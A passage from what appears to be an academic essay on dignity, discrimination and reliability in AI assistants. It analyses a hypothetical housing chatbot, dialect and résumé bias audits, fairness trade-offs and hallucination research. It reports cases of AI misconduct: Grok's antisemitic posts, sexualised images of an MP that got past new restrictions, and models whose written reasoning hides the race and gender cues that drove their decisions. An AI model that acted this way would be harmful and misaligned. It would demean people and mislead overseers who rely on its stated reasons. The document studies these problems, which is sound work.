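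Holdier and Weirich suggest three sources for the apps' authority. Popular apps might set the standard for what dating is; the Chinese chatbot Xiaoice had more than 660 million users by 2020, though not all of them used it for romance. Large technology companies could lend their own authority to such apps by promoting them. And users accept the message whenever they move a slider without objecting. The first two are largely predictions, as they acknowledge. The third implies too much, because it would give any product that people use without protest authority over them. Their argument gives good reason to criticise the design of companion apps, but weaker reason to think that the apps have already lowered women's rank.

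### Words that nobody meant

Without claiming that a language model speaks, Holdier and Weirich argue that a company can communicate through one, even though its individual sentences have no author. They compare it to a traffic light, which doesn't speak but which a transport authority uses to issue commands. The comparison works well for features that the company chose, such as the sliders. A stray slur that the developer tried to prevent is more like a light stuck on green. Drivers will still read it as permission to go, and the authority must fix it, but nobody decided to let them through.

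Aytekin (2025), in *Should We Be Offended by AI Slurs?*, takes the opposing view that a model can produce insulting words but cannot insult anyone. To insult someone, on this view, a speaker must intend to offend, understand the words and have conscious feelings such as contempt. A language model meets none of these conditions, so its slur has only the outward form of an insult. Aytekin still thinks people are right to take offence, because the words reproduce real prejudice and the people who design, deploy and regulate the system are accountable for it.

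Aytekin's conditions are plausible for insults but too strict for degradation. A bored official who reads out a segregation rule may feel no contempt and intend only to finish the shift, but the rule still ranks people. If a hotel's printer produced a "Whites Only" sign by mistake and a porter put it up without looking, the sign would turn guests away until somebody took it down. Both texts degrade people because they carry an institution's authority, which takes the place of the malice in an insult. This suggests that the city's assistant can degrade a tenant without any intention behind its reply, provided the city lets that reply stand as its own. A general chatbot that someone uses at home has neither institutional authority nor intention behind its words. It can upset that person, but the argument that it lowers their standing is weak.

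### Public posts, private replies and named people

In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic posts on the social network X. Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025) describes memes, conspiracy theories and responses that praised Adolf Hitler. Grok also briefly called itself "MechaHitler". Other posts offended Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk, and a Turkish court blocked access to Grok after it insulted the country's president.

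These posts come closer to Waldron's concern than anything a housing assistant is likely to write. Anyone could see them, including Jewish users who had not asked Grok anything, and praise for Hitler from a prominent account may well encourage people who already admire him. Deleting the posts removed them from the public view that Waldron cares about, but people who had read them would still remember them. Insults to a prime minister are different because, even when crude, they don't usually deny that the person is an equal citizen, and a democracy needs room for rude remarks about those in power.

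Mykola Makhortykh and Elizaveta Kuznetsova argue in the journal Digital Hate Review (2026) that attention to viral cases hides the routine ways AI misrepresents the Holocaust. One of their examples is the app Historical Figures, in which chatbots imitating Nazi officials expressed remorse and claimed to have tried to prevent the genocide. Such replies contain no slurs and may even sound decent, but they shift blame away from the perpetrators.

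Private replies leave the public assurance Waldron describes largely intact, but other people cannot dispute them. Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the UK government, told Index on Censorship that when chatbots give extremist advice in people's bedrooms, nobody else can disagree with it. Similarly, only the reader can challenge a demeaning presupposition in a chat about housing.

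Who that reader is matters a great deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* distinguishes assaultive speech, which attacks its target face to face, from propagandistic speech, which often circulates among people outside the target group. When the assistant calls a tenant a parasite, the reply resembles assaultive speech. When it tells a caseworker that migrant families are hard on their flats, the reply resembles propaganda, though only one person reads it. A family that never sees the remark keeps its sense of assurance, but it may have lost standing with the caseworker who decides on its application. Waldron's argument would not cover this second case, although it may be the more damaging of the two.

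A British court is now considering a further issue raised by attacks on a named person. In January 2026, users had Grok make fake bikini images of Jess Asato, a Labour member of parliament who had criticised its role in producing sexualised images of women. Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026) reports that other images showed her with a swastika, or pregnant with quintuplets in a kitchen, and a video showed men drugging her with chloroform before an implied sexual assault. Asato says X repeatedly rejected complaints and removed the material only after a lawyer intervened.

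Asato sued xAI at the High Court in London in June for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law. In July, she asked the court to make the company install permanent safeguards (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Her lawyers allege that Grok sometimes added sexual details that users had not requested. The company, now called SpaceXSI, denies liability. It says it has removed the images that broke its terms, including the video (Claims Journal, 2026, *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit*). It argues that reasonable viewers would recognise the remaining images as fictitious, so they can't breach her privacy, and that it did not determine what users typed. Asato replies that the company "wants to have it both ways", because it built the model and published the results from an account it controls. The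 court has not yet ruled.

Whatever its legal merits, the argument that the images are obviously fake addresses the fear that people will believe them, not the complaint about dignity. In ABC News' *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026), Asato says it is as if "somebody has digitally stripped me without my consent", which can be true even if nobody is deceived. Kant's idea that people are not things for others to use explains this complaint better than Waldron's idea of assurance does, although the images may also threaten assurance if they discourage other women in politics from speaking out. The material consists of images and video, but a chatbot could write a sexual story about a named tenant, and the same objection would apply.

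| | Public posts | Private replies | Attacks on a named person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Grok's posts praising Hitler | "Parasite" in a housing chat; a remark to a caseworker | Fake images of Asato |
| Who sees it | Anyone, including the group attacked | One reader, who may or may not be the target | The person, and often the public |
| Main concern for dignity | The whole group's assurance of equal standing | An insult from an official source, or lower standing with one decision-maker | Use of someone's likeness or name without consent |
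| Who can answer it | Officials, journalists and other users | The reader, or the deployer if it checks its records | The person, though the platform controls removal |

### Answering toxic output or removing it

Lepoutre accepts Waldron's account of the harm but disputes the remedy. Bans restrict the political freedom of people with hateful views, some of whom are poor and already feel ignored, so another response would be preferable if it protected the targets equally well. Leaving the targets to answer for themselves is not good enough, because it puts the burden on them and because a member of a minority can't credibly declare on society's behalf, as the state can, that the minority is wanted. Lepoutre therefore adopts a proposal from the political theorist Corey Brettschneider, under which officials publicly condemn hate speech and the government supports civil rights groups, education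 and monuments.

Lepoutre's main example is a 2015 exchange in the French Senate. David Rachline, a senator from the far-right Front National, attacked the justice minister, Christiane Taubira, over her call for humane treatment of criminals. Taubira answered in detail and accused his party of always looking for scapegoats, and most of the Senate stood to applaud. Lepoutre argues that this showed publicly how isolated such views were, which a ban could not have done. Waldron had objected that official billboards about justice would be "creepy", and Lepoutre replies that nobody finds anti-racism banners at football matches creepy. The applause is evidence of what senators thought, but the example doesn't show how safe it made minority citizens feel.

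Lepoutre's case against bans is much weaker when the speech comes from a city's own software. A filter that stops the assistant from calling tenants parasites takes away nobody's political voice, as long as it does not also silence tenants, which is a separate problem. Readers' interests matter more with general chatbots. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, a researcher on free speech at Vanderbilt University, told Index on Censorship that heavy restrictions on chatbots would narrow the range of views that users can find. A tenant asking the city's assistant about rent arrears does not face that loss.

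The positive half of Lepoutre's argument applies fully to the city, because a filter does nothing for a tenant who has already read the insult. If the reply is degrading because it carries the housing office's authority, an answer from that office is well suited to undoing it. Deleting the chat does not give the tenant an answer. A signed message would restore some of the assurance if it said that the reply was wrong, that the city does not regard tenants this way and that the application is unaffected. The city can send one only if it knows about the reply, so it needs to check conversation records as well as wait for complaints. Whether the developer should also apologise depends on how it and the city divide their responsibilities.

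### Twenty replies in 100,000

Suppose 20 of the assistant's 100,000 replies in a month demean somebody and reach users despite the filters. That is 0.02% of replies, or 240 a year. The rate is useful for comparing two versions of the assistant, and the count helps the city decide how many staff it needs to contact the people affected. The rate also corrects the impression one viral screenshot might give that such replies are common.

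The average can conceal who receives the abuse. If all 20 replies occur in the 2,000 conversations in which tenants mention benefits, the rate for those conversations is 1%, fifty times the overall figure. A tenant who mentions benefits in one conversation a month then has a yearly risk of

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%

of receiving at least one demeaning reply, if the risk is the same each time. The overall rate would suggest about 0.24%. For equal standing the 11% matters more, because it describes a service that is noticeably worse for one group.

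Demeaning replies are hard to count when they are rare. If one reply in 5,000 is demeaning, an assessor who reads 5,000 replies chosen at random has a 37% chance of finding none. After a clean sample of *n* replies, meaning one with no demeaning replies, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). For a model that produces 100,000 replies a month, a clean sample of 5,000 is therefore compatible with 60 demeaning replies a month. Ruling out a rate above one in 5,000 would take a clean sample of about 15,000.

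The city could have software read everything instead. Suppose a detector catches 90% of demeaning replies and wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand. Out of 100,000 replies, it would flag 18 of the 20 demeaning ones and about 100 harmless ones. Only 15% of its alarms would be correct, and a report that counted alarms would give nearly six times the true number of demeaning replies. Detectors can also miss contempt that is indirect. Patrick Wu and colleagues, also writing in Digital Hate Review, cite a study of 304 newspaper comments that equated Israel's actions with Nazism. Only one did so explicitly, and the rest used irony, analogies or coded language that a keyword search would miss. People wrote those comments, but an assistant's reply such as "Even tenants on benefits can keep a flat tidy" is hard to detect for the same reason.

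Figures from provoked conversations show what a model can be made to produce, not how often it demeans ordinary users. The South Korean students judged 63% of their attempts to draw out a stereotype successful. A model could fail that often when provoked and still demean only one ordinary user in 5,000, because few tenants try to make a housing assistant insult them. The provoked rate matters most when the output harms someone other than the user, as in Asato's case, because a low rate among ordinary users gives that person little protection against one determined user. Claims Journal reports that Reuters tested Grok in early February, after xAI had announced new restrictions, and still obtained sexualised images when users warned that the people shown did not consent.

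A rate also gives every reply the same weight. Of the 20 demeaning replies, one might be a clumsy remark that the tenant barely notices, and another might go to the caseworker who decides whether a family gets a flat. The monthly count stays at 20 even if a tenant posts a third reply online and 50,000 people see the city's name above the word "parasite", which makes the reply part of the public environment that Waldron describes.

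## Discriminatory output and equality

An assistant that never insults anyone can still treat people unequally. Suppose the assessor collects 100 housing applications in standard English and 100 comparable ones in a minority dialect. The assistant recommends 60 of the standard English applications but only 42 of the dialect ones. No applicant sees anyone else's result, so nobody complains. To judge whether the gap is unfair, the assessor needs to know what equality requires.

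### Equal shares and equal standing

Some theories of equality concern the shares people receive. Luck egalitarianism, as Arneson (1999) summarises it, aims to remove as far as possible the effects of bad luck that people suffer through no fault or choice of their own. Nobody chooses the dialect they grow up with or the tokens a language model happens to sample, so missing out on a flat because of either is bad luck of this kind.

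Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, objected that such theories neglect the inequalities of race, gender, class and caste that egalitarian movements have fought. Anderson's aim is to end oppression and create a community in which people relate to one another as equals. Under a theory of shares, two people are equal if they have the same amount of some good, such as income, but under Anderson's relational theory they are equal when each accepts an obligation to justify their actions by principles acceptable to the other, and neither has to grovel for a hearing. Shares still matter, because people can't take part as equals without food, shelter and knowledge of their options. Discrimination by shops or schools also makes people second-class citizens, even if they keep all their political rights.

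The two views can lead to different remedies. Suppose the city reserves extra flats for dialect speakers because their "poor English" holds them back, while caseworkers keep reading summaries that call them inarticulate. Dialect speakers might then get an equal share of flats, but Anderson would object that the city bases these tenants' claim on their inferiority. Luck egalitarianism explains more directly why a random error that deprives a family of a home matters even when it follows no social hierarchy.

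### Three accounts of why discrimination is wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* starts with a generic definition of discrimination as disadvantaging someone because of a trait they have. If "because of" refers to motives, a program without motives can't discriminate, though the people who use it can. If it refers to causes, a program can discriminate, and the usual test is whether the person would have escaped the disadvantage without the trait. The causal reading also covers indirect discrimination, in which a rule that mentions no group still disadvantages one. An assistant that marks applications down for nonstandard grammar would discriminate indirectly against dialect speakers.

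Discrimination can wrong people without leaving them worse off. In the encyclopedia's example, a boss fires a woman for sexist reasons that he hides, and she then finds a better-paid job. There are three proposed explanations of why this is still wrong.

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, that is, when it expresses disrespect for their equal moral status and comes from someone with power over them. What an act expresses depends on history, so firing people for being women demeans them, while firing them for the number of syllables in their surname is only arbitrary. When a housing office's assistant remarks that migrant families are hard on their flats, it repeats an old insult, and it does so with the city's power. An unfair recommendation based on dialect plausibly demeans too, because people have long treated nonstandard speech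 as a sign of stupidity. It is less clear whether worse service demeans. An assistant that "corrects" a tenant's grammar implies that the dialect is a mistake, but one that just misunderstands the tenant more often may not express anything. Critics also doubt that a conventional meaning matters morally by itself, since a tourist who innocently uses a local slur and hurts nobody seems to have done nothing wrong.

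Eidelson (2015) argues that some discrimination is wrong in itself because it disrespects people's personhood. Decision-makers show respect by giving everyone's interests equal weight and by treating people as individuals. Treating people as individuals roughly means taking account of how each person has actually lived and not presuming that they will choose as others in their group do. A caseworker who believes the remark about migrants and disregards a family's ten spotless inspections fails to do this. The assistant doesn't deliberate, so on this account the disrespect in an unfair recommendation has to come from people. An official who knows about the gap of 18 and leaves the assistant running gives dialect speakers' interests too little weight, as does a developer that never checks how well its model understands dialects. An official who tested carefully and missed the gap may not have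 done so. An assessor who relies on Eidelson therefore needs emails and minutes that show what people knew and did, as well as the assistant's output.

In *A Pluralist Answer to the Question of Inequality*, Moreau argues that all wrongful discrimination fails to treat people as equals, and can do so in more than one way. It can subordinate a group, giving its members less power and less chance to be heard than others. It can deny people a basic good, one they need to be full participants in society and to be seen as such. It can also infringe their deliberative freedom, the freedom to make decisions about their lives without always having to treat a trait such as race as a disadvantage. The remark about migrants mainly subordinates them, while an unfair recommendation can do all three, since a home is plausibly a basic good.

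Moreau's account is the most helpful of the three for understanding worse service. For Moreau, subordination includes arrangements that seem neutral but suit a dominant group and make everyone else look abnormal. An assistant that works best in standard English fits that description. A tenant who has a nephew rewrite each message about a leak before sending it has also lost some deliberative freedom, even if the city repairs every leak.

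In *Three ways of failing to treat others as equals*, Hellman replies that concerns about losing basic goods and deliberative freedom are both fundamentally concerns about subordination. The tenant's case supports this to some extent. Most people adjust their language for an office, and this seems unjust mainly when others look down on the way they normally speak. But if Hellman is right, Moreau's account offers much less to people from groups that nobody looks down on.

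### Changing one detail at a time

A paired audit applies the causal test directly. The assessor copies an application, changing only one signal of group membership, such as the surname or dialect, and submits each version separately with the instructions the city actually uses. Each version should be submitted several times because the model draws tokens partly at random. If the recommendation rates differ across many pairs by more than chance would explain, the signal caused the difference. Researchers first used this design on people, for example by sending employers résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. In the "matched guise" studies that inspired the dialect audits, listeners judged recordings of speakers of two dialects.

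Changing only one thing is difficult. The philosopher Lily Hu argues that the test can become circular, because the auditor must decide which related facts to hold fixed, and that decision already depends on what counts as treating someone differently because of the trait. If an application lists a mosque's imam as a referee, an auditor who swaps the surname must decide whether to keep the imam. Keeping him isolates the effect of the name, but replacing him may better test for religious discrimination. The best an auditor can do is disclose the choice and, where possible, run both versions.

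### Dialect prejudice up to GPT-4

The best-known dialect audit, published in *Nature*, is now mainly of historical interest. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 versions of five models, the most recent being GPT-4. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy". They also ran the test on unrelated tweets in the two dialects, because speakers of different dialects often write about different things.

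The adjectives came from a series of studies of American stereotypes that began in 1933. When the researchers asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive stereotypes. When dialect was the only clue, the models' associations were more negative than any those studies had recorded in people. The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials in which the defendant's words were the only evidence, they favoured conviction for 68.7% of texts in African American English and 62.1% of those in standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% of cases with standard English.

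No court decides cases this way, so the percentages measure an association in the models, not its likely effect in a real service. The association seems specific to the dialect, because tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text ruled out a general bias against nonstandard writing. Larger models showed more of this covert prejudice and less overt prejudice. Training on human feedback improved what models produced about African Americans when the group was named, but had no clear effect on the dialect associations. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers had tried to remove overt racism but had not thought to train models to treat dialects equally.

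### Dialect audits in 2026

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reused the 2,019 pairs with three newer models, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as politeness and laziness. The paper reports the differences as Cohen's *d*, the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

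When the models rated tweets one at a time, they favoured standard English on nearly every trait, with a *d* of about 0.6 to 0.7 for articulateness and much smaller values for determination. Most of the disparities grew when the models saw both tweets together, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. That is worrying for a housing office, which ranks applicants against one another. But further versions of Llama did not consistently show the increase, so it may depend on the model. In the side-by-side test, DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model became even more biased when the prompt named the dialects. Hofmann and colleagues found that older models described African Americans as a group politely, but such politeness evidently doesn't ensure fair treatment of a text labelled with its dialect.

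These audits test models' judgements about people, but a model can also serve some users less well, for instance by understanding them less accurately. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open-weight models preferred standard English continuations even when the preceding text was in African American English. The preference was strongest for constructions such as "ain't nobody". One likely cause is the dialect's rarity in training data. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, cite research that found African American English in at most 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, partly because automated quality and toxicity filters remove it disproportionately.

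Haq and Saldías's own results are more mixed. They gave two small open models 2,219 sentence openings about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for one-sentence continuations. Some requests began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male", while others were written in African American English or Singlish, the English of Singapore, without stating an identity. Stating a Black identity led to more refusals and to answers less like the Wikipedia text the openings came from. Writing in dialect cut refusals almost to zero and brought the answers slightly closer to the Wikipedia text, but made them more negative, especially about politics and religion.

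Dialect users thus got more answers and harsher ones, so whether the service was worse depends on what counts as good service. The researchers also wrote the dialect instructions with a language model's help ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this") rather than collecting them from native speakers. For a housing assistant, the assessor could decide in advance that good service means understanding the question, giving the right deadline and being civil, and then use messages from real tenants to score the assistant on each of these separately for each dialect.

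### Hiring tests that favoured Black and female candidates

Bias can also run in the opposite direction from the one most auditors look for. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models to screen résumés whose names signalled race and gender, and always included an instruction not to discriminate. In simple tests, gaps in interview rates nearly vanished. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black over White candidates and women over men. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o all showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the company was Meta.

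The bias persisted when Karvonen and Marks deleted the remarks about diversity from the company descriptions. It disappeared when the commercial models wrote out their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Race and gender never appeared in the written reasoning, even for 63 résumés on which Claude's decision changed with the candidate's apparent group. A caseworker therefore can't rely on the housing assistant's stated reasons for a recommendation to reveal bias.

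The size of the effect in real hiring is uncertain because the tests mostly left out detailed job descriptions. Karvonen and Marks cite a large study that included them and found biases of only 1 to 2%. The direction of the effect doesn't contradict the dialect audits, since names and ways of writing are different signals. An applicant favored for their name could still be penalized for their dialect, and an audit of names alone would not detect the penalty.

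The three accounts differ on how strong a complaint a White man has if he misses an interview for this reason. On Eidelson's account, he has a complaint if an employer knowingly gives his interests less weight because of his race. His complaint is weaker on Hellman's account, because rejecting a White man doesn't usually express that he is inferior. Moreau could say that he lost deliberative freedom or a basic good, but only if those wrongs don't depend on subordination, which Hellman disputes. Anderson's view helps his case, because Anderson wants careers open to talent and so objects to discrimination even among relatively privileged people.

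Repairing past exclusion may justify a deliberate policy of preferring disadvantaged groups, as some people argue, but it is a poor defence of this result. Nobody chose the preference or set its limits, and it appeared or disappeared depending on the wording of the prompt.

Karvonen and Marks also tested a remedy on open models. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these for text about each of two groups, took the direction *u* that separates the averages, and found the midpoint *b* between them along that direction. For each new list *v*, they then computed

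*v′* = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

which moves the list to the midpoint and leaves the rest of it unchanged. Interview gaps fell below 2.5 points and usually below 1, while scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The method requires access to the model's internals, so it is a tool for developers more than for cities. Nor did the researchers try it on dialect, where another remedy has had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same scores, which reduced the disparity on about half of the traits and widened it on others.

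### Results that depend on the task

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, gave seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, about 45,000 prompts spread over seven tasks. They scored each model by

stereotype score = stereotypical choices ÷ prompts answered

where 0.5 means no overall preference. When GPT-5.4-mini had to choose which of two people should get authority or resources, it refused 23% of the time, and whenever it answered it picked the stereotypical option, for a score of 1.00. When it completed sentences about the same groups, it scored 0.57. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.16 when judging which of two sentences was more plausible, so its answers went against the stereotypes.

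Kumar and colleagues, who work at the company Enkrypt AI, conclude that safety training suppresses stereotypes in obvious tests and leaves them in place elsewhere. Their figures don't fully fit this conclusion, because the models' average score was 0.98 when choosing between people, the most obvious test of all. The safer conclusion is that a score on one task predicts little about another, so a developer's good result on a question-answering test is weak evidence about housing recommendations. The city therefore has to test the task the assistant performs, and it should test for more than racial bias. Averaged over all tasks, the scores for class (0.76) and accent (0.71) were higher than the score for race (0.61), though the uncertainty ranges for accent and race overlap.

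### The gap in the housing applications

The city's own figures are 60 recommendations out of 100 for standard English and 42 out of 100 for the dialect, a gap of 18 percentage points. With only 100 applications in each group, some of this could be chance. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 100 + 0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.070

or 7 points, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from about 4 to 32 points. The data therefore count against there being no gap, but leave its size very uncertain. If 500 households a year apply in the dialect, the assistant may be withholding anything from about 20 to 160 recommendations.

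The ratio of the rates is 42 ÷ 60 = 0.70. Under a rule of thumb in US federal guidelines on hiring, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is a sign of possible discrimination. The assistant would have needed to recommend 48 of the dialect applications to reach 0.80. The rule was made for employment, not housing, and failing it does not prove discrimination even in hiring. The ratio is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.53 to 0.93, which includes 0.80. Ratios also depend on how common recommendations are. Rates of 98% and 80% differ by the same 18 points but pass the rule, while rates of 2% and 1% fail it although they differ by only one point.

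None of these figures shows what caused the gap. The dialect applications were comparable to the others but not identical, and they might have been shorter or have described medical needs in less detail. The city can check by rewriting each dialect application in standard English and submitting both versions. Suppose that in 20 of 100 such pairs the assistant recommends only the standard version, and in 2 pairs only the dialect version. The gap is again 18 points, but the interval narrows to about 10 to 26 because each application is compared with its own rewrite. Differences in need or medical detail can no longer explain the result.

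Even a perfect paired audit can't show which rate is correct. If caseworkers independently judge that 50 of each 100 applicants qualify, the assistant's rate is too high for one group and too low for the other. If they judge that 60 of each 100 qualify, the rate is too low only for dialect speakers. The audit also can't show how often staff overrule the assistant, or how many families lose a home because of it.

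### The objection from true averages

Someone might defend the assistant by arguing that it only reflects real differences between groups. If dialect speakers are on average less likely to qualify, or migrant families damage their flats more often, then on this view the assistant is accurate, and any objection should be to those differences rather than to the assistant.

The defence depends on the averages being true, but a model's training text is a poor record of what members of a group do. The associations that Hofmann and colleagues found, such as "dirty" and "stupid", are not statistics about anybody. The defence is weaker still in the paired version of the housing audit, because both applications describe the same household, and rewording an application can't change how much the household needs a flat.

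Suppose, though, that 10% of migrant households and 5% of other households really do damage their flats. An assistant that marks down every migrant family treats 90% of them as likely to cause damage they won't cause. Eidelson's requirement forbids letting the group average replace a family's own record when that record is available, but it doesn't forbid all use of the average.

An average can also be accurate but irrelevant to the decision. The city allocates flats by need, and the risk of damage is not part of need. Even when a trait is relevant to a decision-maker's goals, that may not excuse its use. A restaurant owner whose customers are racist may make more money by refusing to hire Black waiters, but most people would still call the refusal discriminatory. Some averages also reflect earlier unfairness. If the city has tended to give migrant families its oldest flats, its records will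 show more repairs for those families, and an assistant that uses the records will penalise them for the city's own decisions.

The objection is right about some uses of group information. Chien and Danks's warning about creditworthiness applies here too, since hiding a real difference can deprive people of help. If speakers of the dialect often misunderstand one question on the form, the city should know that and rewrite the question. This use of the average helps the group's members without judging any of them by what the others do.

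### When fairness measures conflict

Paired audits test whether an assistant treats like cases alike. Other measures compare whole groups of real applicants, whose needs may differ, and these measures can conflict. Suppose 50 of every 100 applicants in group A qualify for priority help, but only 20 of every 100 in group B. In both groups, the assistant recommends priority help for 80% of those who qualify and 20% of those who don't.

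| Per 100 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualify | 50 | 20 |
| Qualify and get a recommendation | 40 | 16 |
| Don't qualify but get a recommendation | 10 | 16 |
| All recommendations | 50 | 32 |
| Share of recommendations that are correct | 80% | 50% |

The error rates are equal, so a qualified applicant has the same chance of being recommended in either group. But group B's recommendation rate is only 0.64 times group A's, which fails the four-fifths rule. Recommendations are also less reliable for group B, since half of them are wrong, and caseworkers may learn to distrust recommendations for that group.

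The city could make recommendations equally reliable by cutting the wrong ones in group B from 16 to 4. That would be 5% of the unqualified applicants in group B, against 20% in group A, so the error rates would no longer match. It could instead recommend 50 people in each group, but only 20 in group B qualify, so at least 30 of those recommendations would be wrong. The conflict follows from arithmetic. If a share *q* of a group qualifies, and the assistant recommends a share *t* of those who qualify and a share *f* of those who don't, then

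share of recommendations that are correct = *qt* ÷ (*qt* + (1 − *q*)*f*)

If *t* and *f* are the same for two groups but *q* differs, the result must also differ, unless the assistant never recommends an unqualified person (*f* = 0) or never recommends a qualified one (*t* = 0). Better models reduce the conflict by making fewer errors, but no adjustment removes it while errors remain and the groups' needs differ.

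The choice between the measures is a moral one. A qualified applicant cares most about equal error rates, and a caseworker about reliable recommendations. Someone who suspects that the rules for who qualifies are unjust cares most about equal numbers of recommendations. Relational equality gives some support to equal error rates here, because the city could explain them to a qualified applicant in group B but would find it hard to justify missing qualified people in that group more often to keep its recommendations reliable.

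However, the conflict doesn't justify the gap between the two versions of an application. Both versions describe the same people, so *q* is identical and the assistant can satisfy all these measures at once.

Neuman (2026) concludes in *Justice After Identity* that calling a result biased presupposes a standard that the result departs from, such as equal treatment, proportional numbers, need or repair for past injustice. Karvonen and Marks call the models in their study biased because race and gender changed the decisions. Someone who thinks employers should make up for past exclusion could accept all of their figures and still dispute the word "biased". Many political disputes about biased AI are similar disagreements about which standard to apply.

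Some standards are still better than others. Rawls's test for fair terms counts against ranking people by dialect as much as by surname. The city has publicly promised to allocate flats by need, so an auditor who measures the assistant against need is holding the city to that promise. A critic who would prefer to allocate flats by time on the waiting list disagrees with the city's policy, and would need an audit that compares applicants who have waited equally long.

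## Unreliable output, trust and informed choice

If the housing assistant says a tenant's deadline is 30 June but it is actually 15 June, the tenant cannot tell from the wording that the reply is wrong, because the same process produces correct and incorrect replies.

### Why models produce confident falsehoods

The usual name for such replies is "hallucinations". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved what the example of Leila's cat suggests, that a model trained only on true sentences would still make errors. Their proof compares writing an answer with the easier task of sorting possible answers into valid and invalid ones. A language model can do the sorting too, if it accepts every answer to which it gives more than a certain probability. Leaving out some correction terms, which are small when a question has many more wrong answers than right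 ones and the model's probabilities are realistic,

rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors in sorting

Sorting is easy when facts follow a pattern, as spelling does. Birthdays follow none, so a model can't work out one that its training text never mentioned. For facts like these, the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training text, because that share helps estimate how many never appear. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. A housing deadline that appears on one city web page and changes every year poses the same problem.

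*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes another proof, which concludes that no language model can avoid falsehoods for every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that errors are inevitable only for models that have just been pretrained. A program that looked up a fixed set of answers, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never state a falsehood. The city's situation is closer to that of this program, since the city needs correct answers to a few hundred questions and can send the rest to a caseworker.

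Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but the tests that developers compete on discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 25% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.25 points on average and admitting ignorance earns 0, so developers who tune a model for high scores train it to guess. If the tests deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would earn an average of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 points, and admitting ignorance would score higher.

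They propose that each test state a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess with a probability *p* of being right then earns, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.5 a mistake costs one point, and at 0.9 it costs nine. This is an argument about incentives, and it leaves open how much less a model would guess if the scoring changed.

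People who rank replies during training add to the problem because they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). A plausible invention can therefore receive a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. Yet the model may already contain the information needed for a warning. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well how likely they are to be right on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, in which the model's probabilities matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning. Both findings concern old models and questions with a short list of answers. It is plausible, then, that an assistant could flag a doubtful deadline, but the city would have to test whether its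 own assistant does.

### Error, lying, bullshit and carelessness

An error is a false statement. A lie, on the traditional definition, is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the hearer to believe. The assistant's "30 June" is an error. It is a lie only if the assistant has beliefs and intentions, and most philosophers who write on the subject doubt that it does.

In a 1986 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying. A liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Philosophers at the University of Glasgow argued in 2024 that everything ChatGPT produces is bullshit, including the true parts, because its designers built it to produce convincing text rather than to represent the world. They distinguished "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from "hard"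 bullshit, which also involves misleading people about what the speaker is trying to do. They were confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind and more tentative about the hard kind. They also considered "hallucination" a bad name for its errors, because the word suggests a system that normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it.

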